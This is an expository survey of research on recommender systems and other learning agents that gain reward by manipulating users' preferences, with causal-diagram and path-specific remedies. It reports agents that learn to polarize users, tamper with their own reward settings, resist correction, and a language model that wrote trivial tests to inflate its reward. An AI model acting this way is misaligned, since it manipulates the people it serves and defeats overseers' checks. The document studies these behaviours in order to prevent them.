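Dean and Morgenstern chose their recommenders' strategies themselves, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, asked what a learning agent would discover if changing users increased its reward. They define user tampering as a recommender manipulating people's opinions to increase long-term engagement. Tampering is learnable if the system can affect a user's interests and a change in them would raise its expected reward. A system exploits user tampering if, in at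 least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect interests. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguished between the presence of an incentive and a learner's pursuit of it.

The agent never observes interests directly. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends appear in the cover photos. Their click histories are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The reward function is the same for both, with each click worth one point. Tampering changes how the user responds but leaves the reward function unchanged, so remedies for agents that interfere with their own reward functions do not carry over easily.

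In the simulation, an agent recommends 30 articles in a row to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. There are five kinds of user. The "strong left" user initially clicks on articles from the three sources with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the centrist with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The other three are a moderate left-wing user and right-wing mirror images of the two left-wing users. When the agent shows partisan users an article from the opposing side, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking on their own side's articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, capping the result at 0.75. This rule is based on experiments in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization.

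Tampering with the strong left user's preferences can increase the agent's total clicks. Showing this user a right-wing article in the first round reduces expected clicks by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Suppose that it also raises the user's click rate for left-wing articles by 5%, from 0.40 to 0.42. The agent then gains 0.02 expected clicks in each of the remaining 29 rounds, or 0.58 in total. At that rate, tampering increases total expected clicks as long as more than 15 rounds remain.

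Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999, so later clicks counted almost as much as immediate ones. With left-wing users, the agent showed mainly centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, despite their low click rate. In the second half it mostly recommended left-wing articles, which the user had become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It followed the same three phases with kinds of user that were not included in training, such as one who clicked on left-wing articles 50% of the time and on other articles 5% of the time.

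With the centrist user, the agent recommended what the user already liked. This was bound to happen, because the polarization rule applies only to partisans. The simulation shows that when an agent can influence some users, it can learn which ones and use that knowledge. It cannot show whether real readers react to opposing articles as the rule assumes.

A much simpler recommender earned about as much reward. It chose at random for the first ten rounds and then stuck with the source that had the highest click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the agent kept converging on the polarizing strategy over several rounds of retraining, even though a less harmful one earned similar rewards. The comparison suggests that, in this environment, a platform could forbid the polarizing strategy without losing much reward. The simpler recommender was not entirely harmless, because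 about a third of its random choices for a partisan user would come from the opposing side.

They chose the simple, table-based form of Q-learning because it provably converges to the best strategy, so their result describes the best strategy in this small world. Industrial systems use neural networks, which might settle on a strategy that is worse for the platform and better for the user. They recommend repeating the experiment with a neural network, longer sessions and more realistic effects on users.

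### Estimating a shift before release

A platform cannot easily check for such effects, because it cannot see its users' preferences and does not know how they change. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose learning both from records that platforms already keep of the list of items each user saw, called a slate, and the item the user chose.

Their method takes a formula for how people choose as given. As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, preferences u and items x are vectors of length one, and engagement is uᵀx. The probability of choosing an item is proportional to its share of the slate multiplied by e^{β uᵀx}, where β measures how consistently people choose what they like. If a slate contains equal shares of an item with engagement 1 and an item with engagement 0, a user with β = 1 picks the first 73% of the time, and a user with β = 4 picks it 98% of the time.

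The authors then train a neural network on past interactions. Given a user's history so far, the network outputs a probability distribution over the user's current preferences. The choice formula turns this distribution into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the actual choices. The training data doesn't include the preferences themselves. The network has to learn to represent them, and how they change, because it can predict choices only through its distribution over preferences.

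To find out what an undeployed recommender would do, they run it against the trained network:

1. The network estimates the user's current preferences from the real history.
2. The new recommender produces a slate, and the network simulates a choice from it.
3. The program adds the slate and the choice to the history as if they had happened, and repeats the process for as many rounds as needed.

Averaging many such runs forecasts how preferences would develop across all users. But forecasts that start from today's users miss any change that earlier recommenders have caused. Carroll and colleagues therefore train two further networks, one to estimate a user's original preferences from later behaviour and one to simulate how those preferences would have developed if a different recommender had been used from the beginning.

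They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. Preferences and items were points on a circle, measured in degrees. The users' preferences changed according to an economic theory in which people partly choose their own tastes, preferring ones they expect to be able to satisfy. The simulated users expected future slates to resemble the current one, so a recommender could change their tastes by changing what they expected to see. They generated 10,000 histories of ten rounds each and used 7,500 for training.

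The network predicted preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that had access to the true rules. It still worked when the choice formula was somewhat wrong, but larger errors made it less accurate. Wrong formulas also made its predictions of choices worse, which a platform could observe and use to improve the formula. The network was least accurate when estimating how users would have developed under a recommender they had never encountered.

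### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues assess predicted preference shifts by comparing them with two "safe shifts" that they are prepared to trust, without defining which shifts are harmful. They treat large departures from the safe shifts as a reason for closer inspection. One safe shift is no shift at all, so the user keeps the initial preferences u_0. The other is the "natural preference shift", which is ideally how preferences would develop in someone who could access and process all content, free of any recommender's selection. Since no such person exists, they use the preferences that the same user would develop if the slates were random.

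They measure the distance between the preferences u_t under a recommender and the safe preferences by asking how much less the user would have enjoyed the same items with the safe preferences:

D = Σ_t E[ x_tᵀu_t − x_tᵀu_t^safe ]

For example, if a user's preferences start at 130 degrees and a recommender shifts them to 270 degrees, then shows items that match them perfectly, engagement is 1. Under the user's initial preferences, the same items would have scored cos 140° = −0.77, so the distance in that round is 1.77.

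The penalized recommender maximizes engagement minus a weighted sum of its distances from the two safe shifts. After we collect terms and rescale, the quantity to maximize is:

Σ_t E[ x_tᵀu_t + ν₁ x_tᵀu_0 + ν₂ x_tᵀu_t^rnd ]

where u_t^rnd stands for the preferences under random slates, and ν₁ and ν₂ are the weights. The experiments set both to 1. In effect, the recommender has to please the same user in three versions, namely the current one, the original one and the one who would have developed under random slates.

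The simulation was deliberately designed to give the recommender an incentive to manipulate users. Users' preferences were at first spread around 130 degrees and, under random slates, tended to drift towards 80 degrees, where β was 1. Users near 270 degrees had a β of 4 and so chose their favourite items much more reliably, which made them worth more to the recommender. Russell described the same advantage of predictable users.

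The table shows total engagement per user over a simulated session. The first column of scores uses the user's preferences at the time, and the next two apply the two kinds of safe preferences to the same items.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
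| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement and drove users towards one region of the circle. By the end, its users were choosing items that, on average, they would have disliked if they had seen random slates. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less far. With the penalty, long-horizon training kept users much closer to both baselines.

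Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement from the penalty as slight, but engagement fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, below the myopic recommender's engagement without a penalty. They also trained the penalized recommenders to maximize the same sum that appears in the last column, so the high totals there show that the training worked. Whether users were better off depends on whether initial preferences and random slates are the right standard.

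These results came from recommenders that trained directly on the simulated users. A platform could not safely train an untested recommender on the public, so the authors repeated the experiment with the recommender training only inside the learned model. The penalized version scored 15.52 under the true rules and 15.15 under the learned model. The unpenalized version scored 3.36 under the true rules and 7.17 under the learned model, which therefore ranked the two correctly but more than doubled the manipulative recommender's score. The learned model also estimated that users would still have liked that recommender's items if they had seen random slates, with a score of 1.48, when the true score was −1.83. A platform that compares recommenders could tolerate this error, but one that approves any recommender above a fixed score might approve a manipulative one.

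Kasirzadeh and Evans had considered a cruder version of the same remedy, in which designers model a user's preferences at the start and reward the system for the engagement this fixed model predicts. They objected that if users later became interested in politics on their own, the system would keep treating them as uninterested. The natural baseline partly meets this objection because it lets preferences change, but it doesn't account for what users want to become. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and penalizes some harmless changes. They also expect real preferences to depend on beliefs about the world, and such preferences would take far more data to learn than those of their simulated users.

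### What people see, what they choose and what they think

Each of these simulations assumes that recommendations change people and then works out what a recommender would do as a result. Most of the evidence on how much real recommendations change people comes from research on political polarization. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides that research into studies of what platforms recommend, what people choose to watch, and how watching affects their attitudes.

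The evidence on YouTube's recommendations is mixed. Ribeiro and colleagues, whose study Liu and colleagues review, collected more than 330,000 videos from 349 channels, with comments by nearly six million users. People who commented on milder fringe channels were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" ones. YouTube's recommendations led to alt-right channels from the milder ones, but not directly from mainstream media. This kind of study cannot separate the algorithm's influence from that of viewers' own interests.

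Automated accounts let researchers study recommendations separately from viewers' interests. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 of them and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing accounts to ideologically extreme content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave accounts the browsing histories of real users, and found that the recommendations soon stopped reflecting an extremist history once an account switched to moderate videos. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of that research, as saying that people who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they typically do. If so, users' own choices account for more of what they watch than the algorithm does, although years of earlier recommendations may have shaped those choices.

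Studies of viewers' choices suggest the same. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tracked people's web browsing and found that views of political videos often came from links on other sites. Chen and colleagues found that viewers of extreme channels tended to be subscribers already. Neither finding rules out that a recommendation first introduced the viewer to the channel.

To measure effects on attitudes, Liu and colleagues built a website that resembled YouTube and filled it with real videos and recommendations collected from the platform. Across four experiments, 8,883 participants watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three experiments, participants answered a survey and came back a week later to watch a randomly assigned opening video. They then chose up to five more videos, each from a menu of four. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the video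 they had just watched. For the others, the menu had two videos from each side. In the fourth experiment, participants watched assigned sequences that either stayed at the same level of extremity or became more extreme. According to *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, from Penn's Computational Social Science Lab, participants watched for 23 minutes on average and then answered questions about policy, the other party and the news media.

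The slanted menu changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed on the site, but it had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. The opening video did affect the attitudes of ideological moderates, so the surveys could detect some change. Because the slanted menu was more one-sided than YouTube's own recommendations at the time, the authors argue that even a dramatic change to the algorithm would have a limited effect in the short term.

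An effect on viewing does not imply an effect on preferences. Someone who picked videos at random would stay on the same side 75% of the time with the slanted menu and 50% of the time with the balanced one, without any change in preferences. To detect such a change, researchers would have to give both groups the same menu after the experiment and compare their choices. The surveys measured opinions, which are different from preferences about what to watch. A person could acquire a lasting taste for angry videos about gun control without changing their opinion on the subject.

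Experiments on the platforms themselves have produced similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, some of them at Meta, Facebook's parent company, studied posts from sources that share a user's politics. Liu and colleagues list it among the large experiments that found no harmful effect. They also review a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Shifting the recommendations towards balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

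A 2025 experiment published in *Science* did affect attitudes, by re-ranking users' feeds on X, formerly Twitter, according to how much hostility posts expressed towards the other party. A researcher commenting on the study for Science Media Centre Spain noted a measurable effect on affective polarization, which is dislike of political opponents rather than disagreement with them. The researcher suggested that this could reconcile the mixed results of earlier experiments, since targeting animosity has an effect, while adjusting the political balance of a feed often does little. The researcher also warned against generalizing, because the experiment took place at the most heated stage of the 2024 US election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics, and measured only short-term effects. Hostility towards opponents is closer to a mood than to a preference for certain posts, but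 it could well influence what people click on next.

### What short experiments can miss

Liu and colleagues say that their results do not rule out effects of long exposure. Dean and Morgenstern's rule shows how much the effects of short and long exposure could differ. Suppose η is 0.001 and a user again starts 60 degrees away from an item. Five showings move the user by about 0.12 degrees, too little for any survey to detect. Two thousand showings, a few years of regular viewing, move them by 47 degrees. But the rule leaves out forgetting and the influence of friends, work and other media, any of which could cancel such small effects. A null result over 23 minutes therefore does not settle whether long exposure shifts preferences.

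The experiments could also have missed large effects on a few people. If one viewer in a hundred moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved, the average would change by 0.01 standard deviations. Even with all 8,883 participants pooled into two equal groups, a simple comparison of averages would have a standard error of about 0.02, too large to reliably detect that change. Yet one in a hundred of YouTube's more than 2.1 billion monthly users is over 21 million people. Liu and colleagues mention small, vulnerable groups as a limitation for this reason. They add that YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and that their experiments cannot show what earlier versions did.

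In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, articles from the opposing side polarize partisans. If that effect were strong and quick, participants in the balanced condition of Liu and colleagues' field experiments, who saw more opposing videos, should have become more polarized than those with the slanted menu. The experiments detected no such difference, although like-minded videos could have hidden it by polarizing the participants with the slanted menu.

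The researchers fixed the slant of the recommendations in advance and didn't adjust it to how each person responded, so none of the experiments tested a recommender that learns how to change its users. Kasirzadeh and Evans's agent, by contrast, learned which way a user leaned and then chose articles that would move that user. Testing that risk on real people would require running a recommender that learns to optimize long-term results for several months, then offering all participants the same items to compare their preferences. It would also expose them to the manipulation it was meant to detect.

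## Removing the incentive with causal diagrams

Under the penalty that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022, a recommender can still gain from shifting its users' preferences, but the penalty counts against that gain. Researchers at DeepMind and the University of Oxford have tried to remove the gain by changing what the system's score depends on. They draw the system, its user and its score as a graph to find out which changes would do that.

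### Reading incentives off a graph

A causal influence diagram is a set of nodes joined by arrows. Decision nodes stand for the system's choices, utility nodes for the quantities it maximizes, and all other nodes for things in its environment, such as a user's opinions. An arrow means one thing directly affects another, and no chain of arrows returns to its starting point. Arrows into a decision node show what the system can observe when it chooses.

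Influence diagrams began as an aid for human decision-makers. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses them to predict what an AI system would gain by influencing its surroundings. In one example, a platform has a model of a user's original opinions, and its feed uses that model to choose posts. The posts and the original opinions together determine the user's influenced opinions, and clicks depend on the posts and the influenced opinions.

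A system has a reason to influence a variable only if its decision can affect the variable and the variable can affect its score:

| Variable | Can the posts change it? | Can it change the clicks? | Possible control incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | no | yes | no |
| Model of the opinions | no | yes, through the choice of posts | no |
| Influenced opinions | yes | yes | yes |
| Clicks | yes | they are the score | yes |

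An earlier version of the analysis, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), tested only whether a variable could affect the score. Carey, Langlois and colleagues objected in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so. The instrumental control incentive, as the 2021 paper defines it, requires both that the agent's decision can affect the variable and that the variable can affect the score.

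The definition uses a counterfactual. Suppose the system makes its usual decision, but a variable X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. Write U for the utility the system actually gets and U_{X_d} for the utility in this hybrid case. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*,

E_π*[ U_{X_d} | pa ] ≠ E_π*[ U | pa ]

where pa stands for what the system observes when it decides.

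We can apply this to the two-post feed by treating the choice of both posts as one decision. The optimal choice is two provocative posts, which get 1.3 expected clicks. Let X be the user's state in the second round, and let d be the choice of two moderate posts, which leaves the user unshifted. In the hybrid case, the feed still shows two provocative posts, but the user is unshifted when the second one appears, so expected clicks fall to 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The other 0.5 expected clicks depend on shifting the user's state, so the feed has a control incentive on that state.

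Often nobody knows the numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that the graph alone settles whether the incentive is possible. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path

decision → … → X → … → utility

A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot show that one exists. If no path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision does not change X. If no path leads from X to the utility, changing X does not change the utility. In both cases the two sides of the definition are equal, so there is no incentive. If a path does run from the decision through X to the utility, the proof constructs probabilities that fit the graph and produce an incentive, but the actual probabilities may differ. For example, if provocative posts shifted the user's mood without changing any click rate, a diagram that allowed mood to affect clicks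 would still contain the path, but there would be nothing to gain from shifting the mood.

The criterion also explains why myopia removes the incentive. When a feed maximizes only the current click, the diagram has no arrow from the user's state after the post to the score. Farquhar and colleagues proved their 2025 result on one-step training by comparing two such diagrams.

### Scoring posts against the original opinions

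Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the feed for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Posts can still change the user's opinions, but no arrow in the diagram leads from the changed opinions to the score, so the control incentive on those opinions disappears. The incentive on predicted clicks remains, so the feed still has a reason to find posts that the user likes.

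The model has to predict what the original user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would receive if the platform offered it on its own. In the two-post feed, this prediction goes wrong if the platform trains the model on its ordinary records and a share f of the users in them have already shifted. The model then predicts a click rate of 0.4 + 0.5f for provocative posts and 0.5 − 0.2f for moderate ones. Once more than one user in seven has shifted, it scores the provocative post higher for everyone. The diagram still has no path through the user's opinions, but the score now includes the effect of earlier posts.

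### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this redesign into a general method. It divides the state of the environment into a robust part S, for which designers can write a sensible reward, and a delicate part Z, for which that is hard and where deliberate action can easily do harm. Its typical example of a delicate state is a person's political beliefs, since there may be no ranking of beliefs that a designer could ethically write down. A market price can be delicate even if a reward for it is easy to specify, because the law may forbid anyone to push the price deliberately.

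Leaving Z out of the reward function does not protect it. The two-post feed's reward counts clicks and never mentions the user's state, but the state affects the clicks. The path-specific objective therefore scores an action by its effects along every path except those through Z. Training works as follows:

1. The designers choose a default behaviour and predict how the delicate state would develop under it.
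2. For each action the system considers, a simulation works out the consequences, but uses the predicted delicate state in place of the one that the action would cause.
3. The system learns to maximize its return in this altered simulation.

The agent chooses an action a to maximize the expected value of U(a, Z_ā), where ā is the default action and Z_ā is the delicate state that would follow from it. The prediction in step 1 must not depend on a, even indirectly, because that would reopen the path through Z.

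In the two-post feed, the protected variable is the user's state. The default is to show moderate posts, so the counterfactual user stays unshifted.

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Clicks from the actual user | Clicks with the user's state held unshifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| moderate | moderate | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| moderate | provocative | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| provocative | moderate | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| provocative | provocative | 1.3 | 0.8 |

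Two provocative posts fall from first place to last, and the system switches to two moderate ones, which lowers clicks by 0.3 per user. This is a loss measured by actual clicks, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that a lower return is expected, because the method is meant for cases where the reward leaves out something that matters.

Designers can choose the counterfactual in three ways. The most principled is to simulate a default policy that they trust, such as random recommendations. If they cannot simulate the whole system, they can specify a rule for how the delicate state tends to develop on its own. The crudest option is to hold the state at a recorded value, either its initial value or its value at the time of the decision.

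Holding the state at its current value lets the system respond to changes it did not seek. In a small test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and earns 10. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long route, because with the person held in place the short route is worth nothing. If the person is already in the river, it takes the short route. Farquhar and colleagues also made this agent act at random one time in ten. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short route, and its reward averaged 1.43.

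Suppose a user's taste is drifting because of something they read elsewhere. A recommender penalized for any distance from the user's initial preferences has an incentive to counteract the drift, while one with the path-specific objective has no incentive to cause or resist it.

### The simulated news site again

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the news-site simulation of Krueger and colleagues, in which population-based training made recommenders shift their users further. They treated readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, assuming that a site may fairly build loyalty by serving people well. The recommenders learned as before, but population-based training used a different score to choose which of them to copy. The new score measured how well a recommender's choices would have done with readers whose interests had stayed at their initial values, developed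 under random recommendations, or developed by a simple rule.

In 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in readers' interests. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took at most 15% longer. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had tried, also looked effective at first because it slowed learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate and so produced more drift.

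Interests still changed considerably under the path-specific objective. They changed somewhat even when the site recommended articles at random, because the simulated readers become more interested in whatever they see. A recommender that predicts well shows a reader the same topic more often, so the reader's interests drift faster, whether or not the drift benefits the recommender.

### Removing an incentive and preventing an effect

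The definition of an instrumental control incentive deliberately leaves out side effects. If changing a variable does not contribute to the score, there is no control incentive, even if every optimal policy makes the same change. Suppose the unshifted user of the two-post feed clicks on provocative posts with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4. With the user's state held unshifted, two provocative posts are worth 1.2 and two moderate ones 1.0, so the system shows the provocative posts. The user shifts as a result, although the system did not choose the posts in order to change the user.

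Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised this problem in a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. As Farquhar and colleagues describe it, a system with no incentive to influence a delicate variable may still do so systematically if the variable is statistically related to the score. They give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalizing.

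Accidental shifts can also accumulate. Suppose the feed holds the user's state at its current value when it scores posts, and picks a post at random one round in ten, as learning systems often do to explore. Each round, an unshifted user has a 5% chance of seeing a provocative post by accident. After 20 rounds, about 64% of users have shifted, and the feed serves them provocative posts from then on because it takes their new state as given. Holding the state at its initial value would avoid this, but the feed would then keep showing moderate posts to people who had changed for reasons unrelated to the feed and now click on them three times in ten.

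Farquhar and colleagues reply with a third condition, stability. A state is stable if actions that do not aim to change it are unlikely to change it for the worse. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already live among many influences pulling in different directions. For stable states, removing the incentive is enough. They admit that stability seems hard to prove, though one bad example can show that a state is unstable. They call stability a contingent, empirical question and a matter of degree.

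Liu and colleagues got null results using slanted menus that did not adapt to individual users, which is some evidence that opinions on gun control and the minimum wage are stable over short periods. Dean and Morgenstern's model instead assumes that tastes in content drift even when the recommender does no planning. If that model is closer to the truth, removing the incentive would leave much of the shift in place.

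### When the system can change its own reward

A system may also be able to influence the score itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analysed this case with the same diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They distinguish the intended reward function from the implemented one, which the agent's actions may alter. In their example, an agent moves around a grid and pushes objects into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there, but the implemented function at first rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. It becomes correct if the agent visits the user's square. Two other squares each flip the reward for one kind of object between −1 and +1.

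An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent flips the settings so that both objects earn +1, and then collects both rocks and diamonds. In the diagram, a path runs from its action through the next reward function to its reward. One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the agent evaluate all future outcomes with its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing directly by changing the function.

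The result depends on what the agent assumes about its own future behaviour. If it takes into account that a changed reward function would change its later actions, it has a reason to keep the current function, so it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. If it plans as though it would always act on the current function, it has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings. It accepts the correction when it passes the user and then collects diamonds. However, this second agent can act inconsistently, since it may spend some rounds pushing rocks in and later have to push them out.

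The same choice arises when a person's preferences serve as the reward function. A feed that serves the user's current tastes has an incentive to stop them from changing if its planning accounts for the fact that it will serve the new tastes after a change. The two-post feed trained on a shifted user behaved this way. Planning as though the tastes would stay the same removes that incentive, but only if rewards depend on the state of the world and not on the later reward function, and the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions.

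Privacy is a reasonable assumption about computer code but a false one about preferences, because people act on what they want. Suppose a feed scores comments by a fixed standard of quality. Changing a user's interests could still raise the score if the changed user writes longer comments. The path then runs from the posts through the user's interests to the comments. Farquhar and colleagues (2022) allow for this by letting the delicate state influence the robust one, and they block those paths as well.

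Everitt and colleagues hoped that later work would turn their principles into practical algorithms and test them. Some of the 2025 experiments by Farquhar and colleagues on one-step training come close to this. In one, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then the code. Its reward depended on whether the code passed, so the model wrote part of its own reward function. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward rose while its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With one-step training, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. In a grid world, ordinary training also produced an agent that blocked the camera its reward depended on and then scored twice.

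### Learning processes that an agent can rig

Most systems that serve people learn their reward function from people's answers and behaviour. If the system acts while it is still learning, it can influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) illustrates this with a child who learns what career to pursue by asking one parent and accepting the answer. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 to a child who has learned to value banking, while becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1 to a child who has learned to value medicine, so a child who maximizes the learned reward asks the mother.

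Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, because the reward function that the agent can expect to learn depends on how it acts. In an unriggable process, the expected reward function is the same for every policy. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that yields 9 points instead of 1, although asking the father and then choosing the same career would have scored higher under both the banker and the doctor reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to this kind of certain loss after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions.

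They also trained agents by Q-learning in a grid version of the story, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking them. Until it asked, its learning process assigned equal probability to each career being right, so it went straight for the banker's money. Its total reward was 4.9 according to that process, but −0.1 by the parents' standard.

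A feed is riggable in the same sense if it defines what users want as whatever they click at the end of a session. It learns that the user loves provocative posts if it shows two provocative ones, and that the user mildly prefers moderate posts if it shows two moderate ones.

An agent can still have an incentive to manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it earns a point if its side loses. Either way, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. A stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover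 but not alter. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents are certain to agree, because either answer then reveals the same fact.

Assistance games meet this condition by assumption, because the person's preference parameter never changes. For other cases, Armstrong and colleagues use a counterfactual. Suppose an agent must maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. It can write the reward itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if it must instead maximize the reward someone would have written had nobody switched it on. In the grid, the counterfactual agent always took its answer from the mother, and it avoided the pointless questions and the refusals to ask.

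Counterfactual learning also has drawbacks. Everitt and colleagues noted in 2019 that such an agent may ignore a correction that people actually make if they would not have made it in the counterfactual world. A feed built this way would ignore any taste that the user acquired through the feed, even one the user is glad to have. The agent also keeps an incentive to learn more about what people want, which could lead it to interrogate them. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance.

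### Where the diagram and the counterfactual come from

All of these guarantees depend on the diagram being accurate. Suppose designers protect users' political opinions, but the provocative post works by making people irritable. The path through their mood stays open, two provocative posts still yield an expected 1.3 clicks, and an analysis of opinions would miss the problem. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper that designers must know the causal relationships. They reply that many of these follow from design choices, such as what the system observes and what its score includes. This applies more to the score than to how posts affect the user's mind.

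The diagram should also include the engineers' procedures. A recommender trained on immediate clicks has no path through the user's later state, but population-based training adds one by selecting on later results. The loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues had a similar problem when the approval came from a model that finished the task, so they require that approval not depend on the observed outcomes of an action.

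A diagram also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. Everitt and colleagues list this among its limits, along with difficulty representing causal relationships that change over time. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper on long-running personal assistants, calls the diagram analysis descriptive and instead proposes installing incentives in a running agent and measuring how much its behaviour changes. An incentive that never enters the agent's decision problem would score zero, however clearly someone had described it. Measuring a real recommender this way could show whether it gains anything from the path through users' preferences.

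Most of the theorems cover one agent making one decision. Farquhar and colleagues (2022) handle later decisions by assuming a fixed policy for them. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) proposes causal games to extend the analysis to several agents and decisions, and models an assistance game as an example. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) builds on the same line of work. A real platform would need such an extension because advertisers, users and the people who write posts all have their own aims.

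The counterfactual is harder to check than the diagram, because no experiment can observe it directly. Suppose a post makes a user visit more often. The extra visits produce clicks, which the designers want to count, but they also expose the user to more posts that change their opinions, an effect the designers want to leave out. To calculate the path-specific objective, the designers would need to know how much the user would click if they visited more often but their opinions developed as if they did not. Farquhar and colleagues accept that experiments cannot identify such effects beyond a single time step. A simulator can calculate them, but only as well as it models the user. A platform must also be able to observe at least part of the psychological state it wants to protect.

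Someone must also choose the default, because random recommendations, no recommendations and the user's opinions on the first day give different counterfactual users. Farquhar and colleagues say that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical question. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that causal analysis cannot tell a change the user welcomes from one they would reject. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight objectives for users whose preferences change, and found that each either can permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

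## Planning when the person's reward function can change

Path-specific objectives and counterfactual learning both need someone to decide which version of the user a system should serve. Carroll and colleagues (2024) built that decision into the model by extending the Markov decision process so that one person can have several reward functions. They worked out which of these functions common training methods implicitly use and compared eight rules for choosing among them.

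### A reward function for each cognitive state

A dynamic reward MDP (DR-MDP) is a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S and A are the states and actions of an ordinary MDP. Θ is the set of cognitive states θ the person can be in, each with its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′). The transition function T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) gives the joint probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, so an action can change the world, the person or both.

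A cognitive state covers anything that affects the person's judgement, including beliefs, moods and preferences. Informally, R_θ is the reward function that the best available reward-learning method would infer for a person in cognitive state θ. Someone who wants breakfast at eight and refuses a second one at nine would then have two reward functions, unless the method could distinguish fullness from a change in preferences. The authors would rather not count fullness or mistaken beliefs as changes in reward, but they doubt that any method can separate these cleanly from preferences.

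In the two-post feed, Θ has two members. The first member's reward function is the user's click rates before the shift, 0.5 for moderate posts and 0.4 for provocative ones. The second's is the click rates after the shift, 0.3 for moderate posts and 0.9 for provocative ones. Either function can score any post, even one shown before the user shifted. Over two rounds, showing two moderate posts has the highest total under the unshifted function. Under the shifted function, showing two provocative posts does, with 1.8 against 0.6 for two moderate ones.

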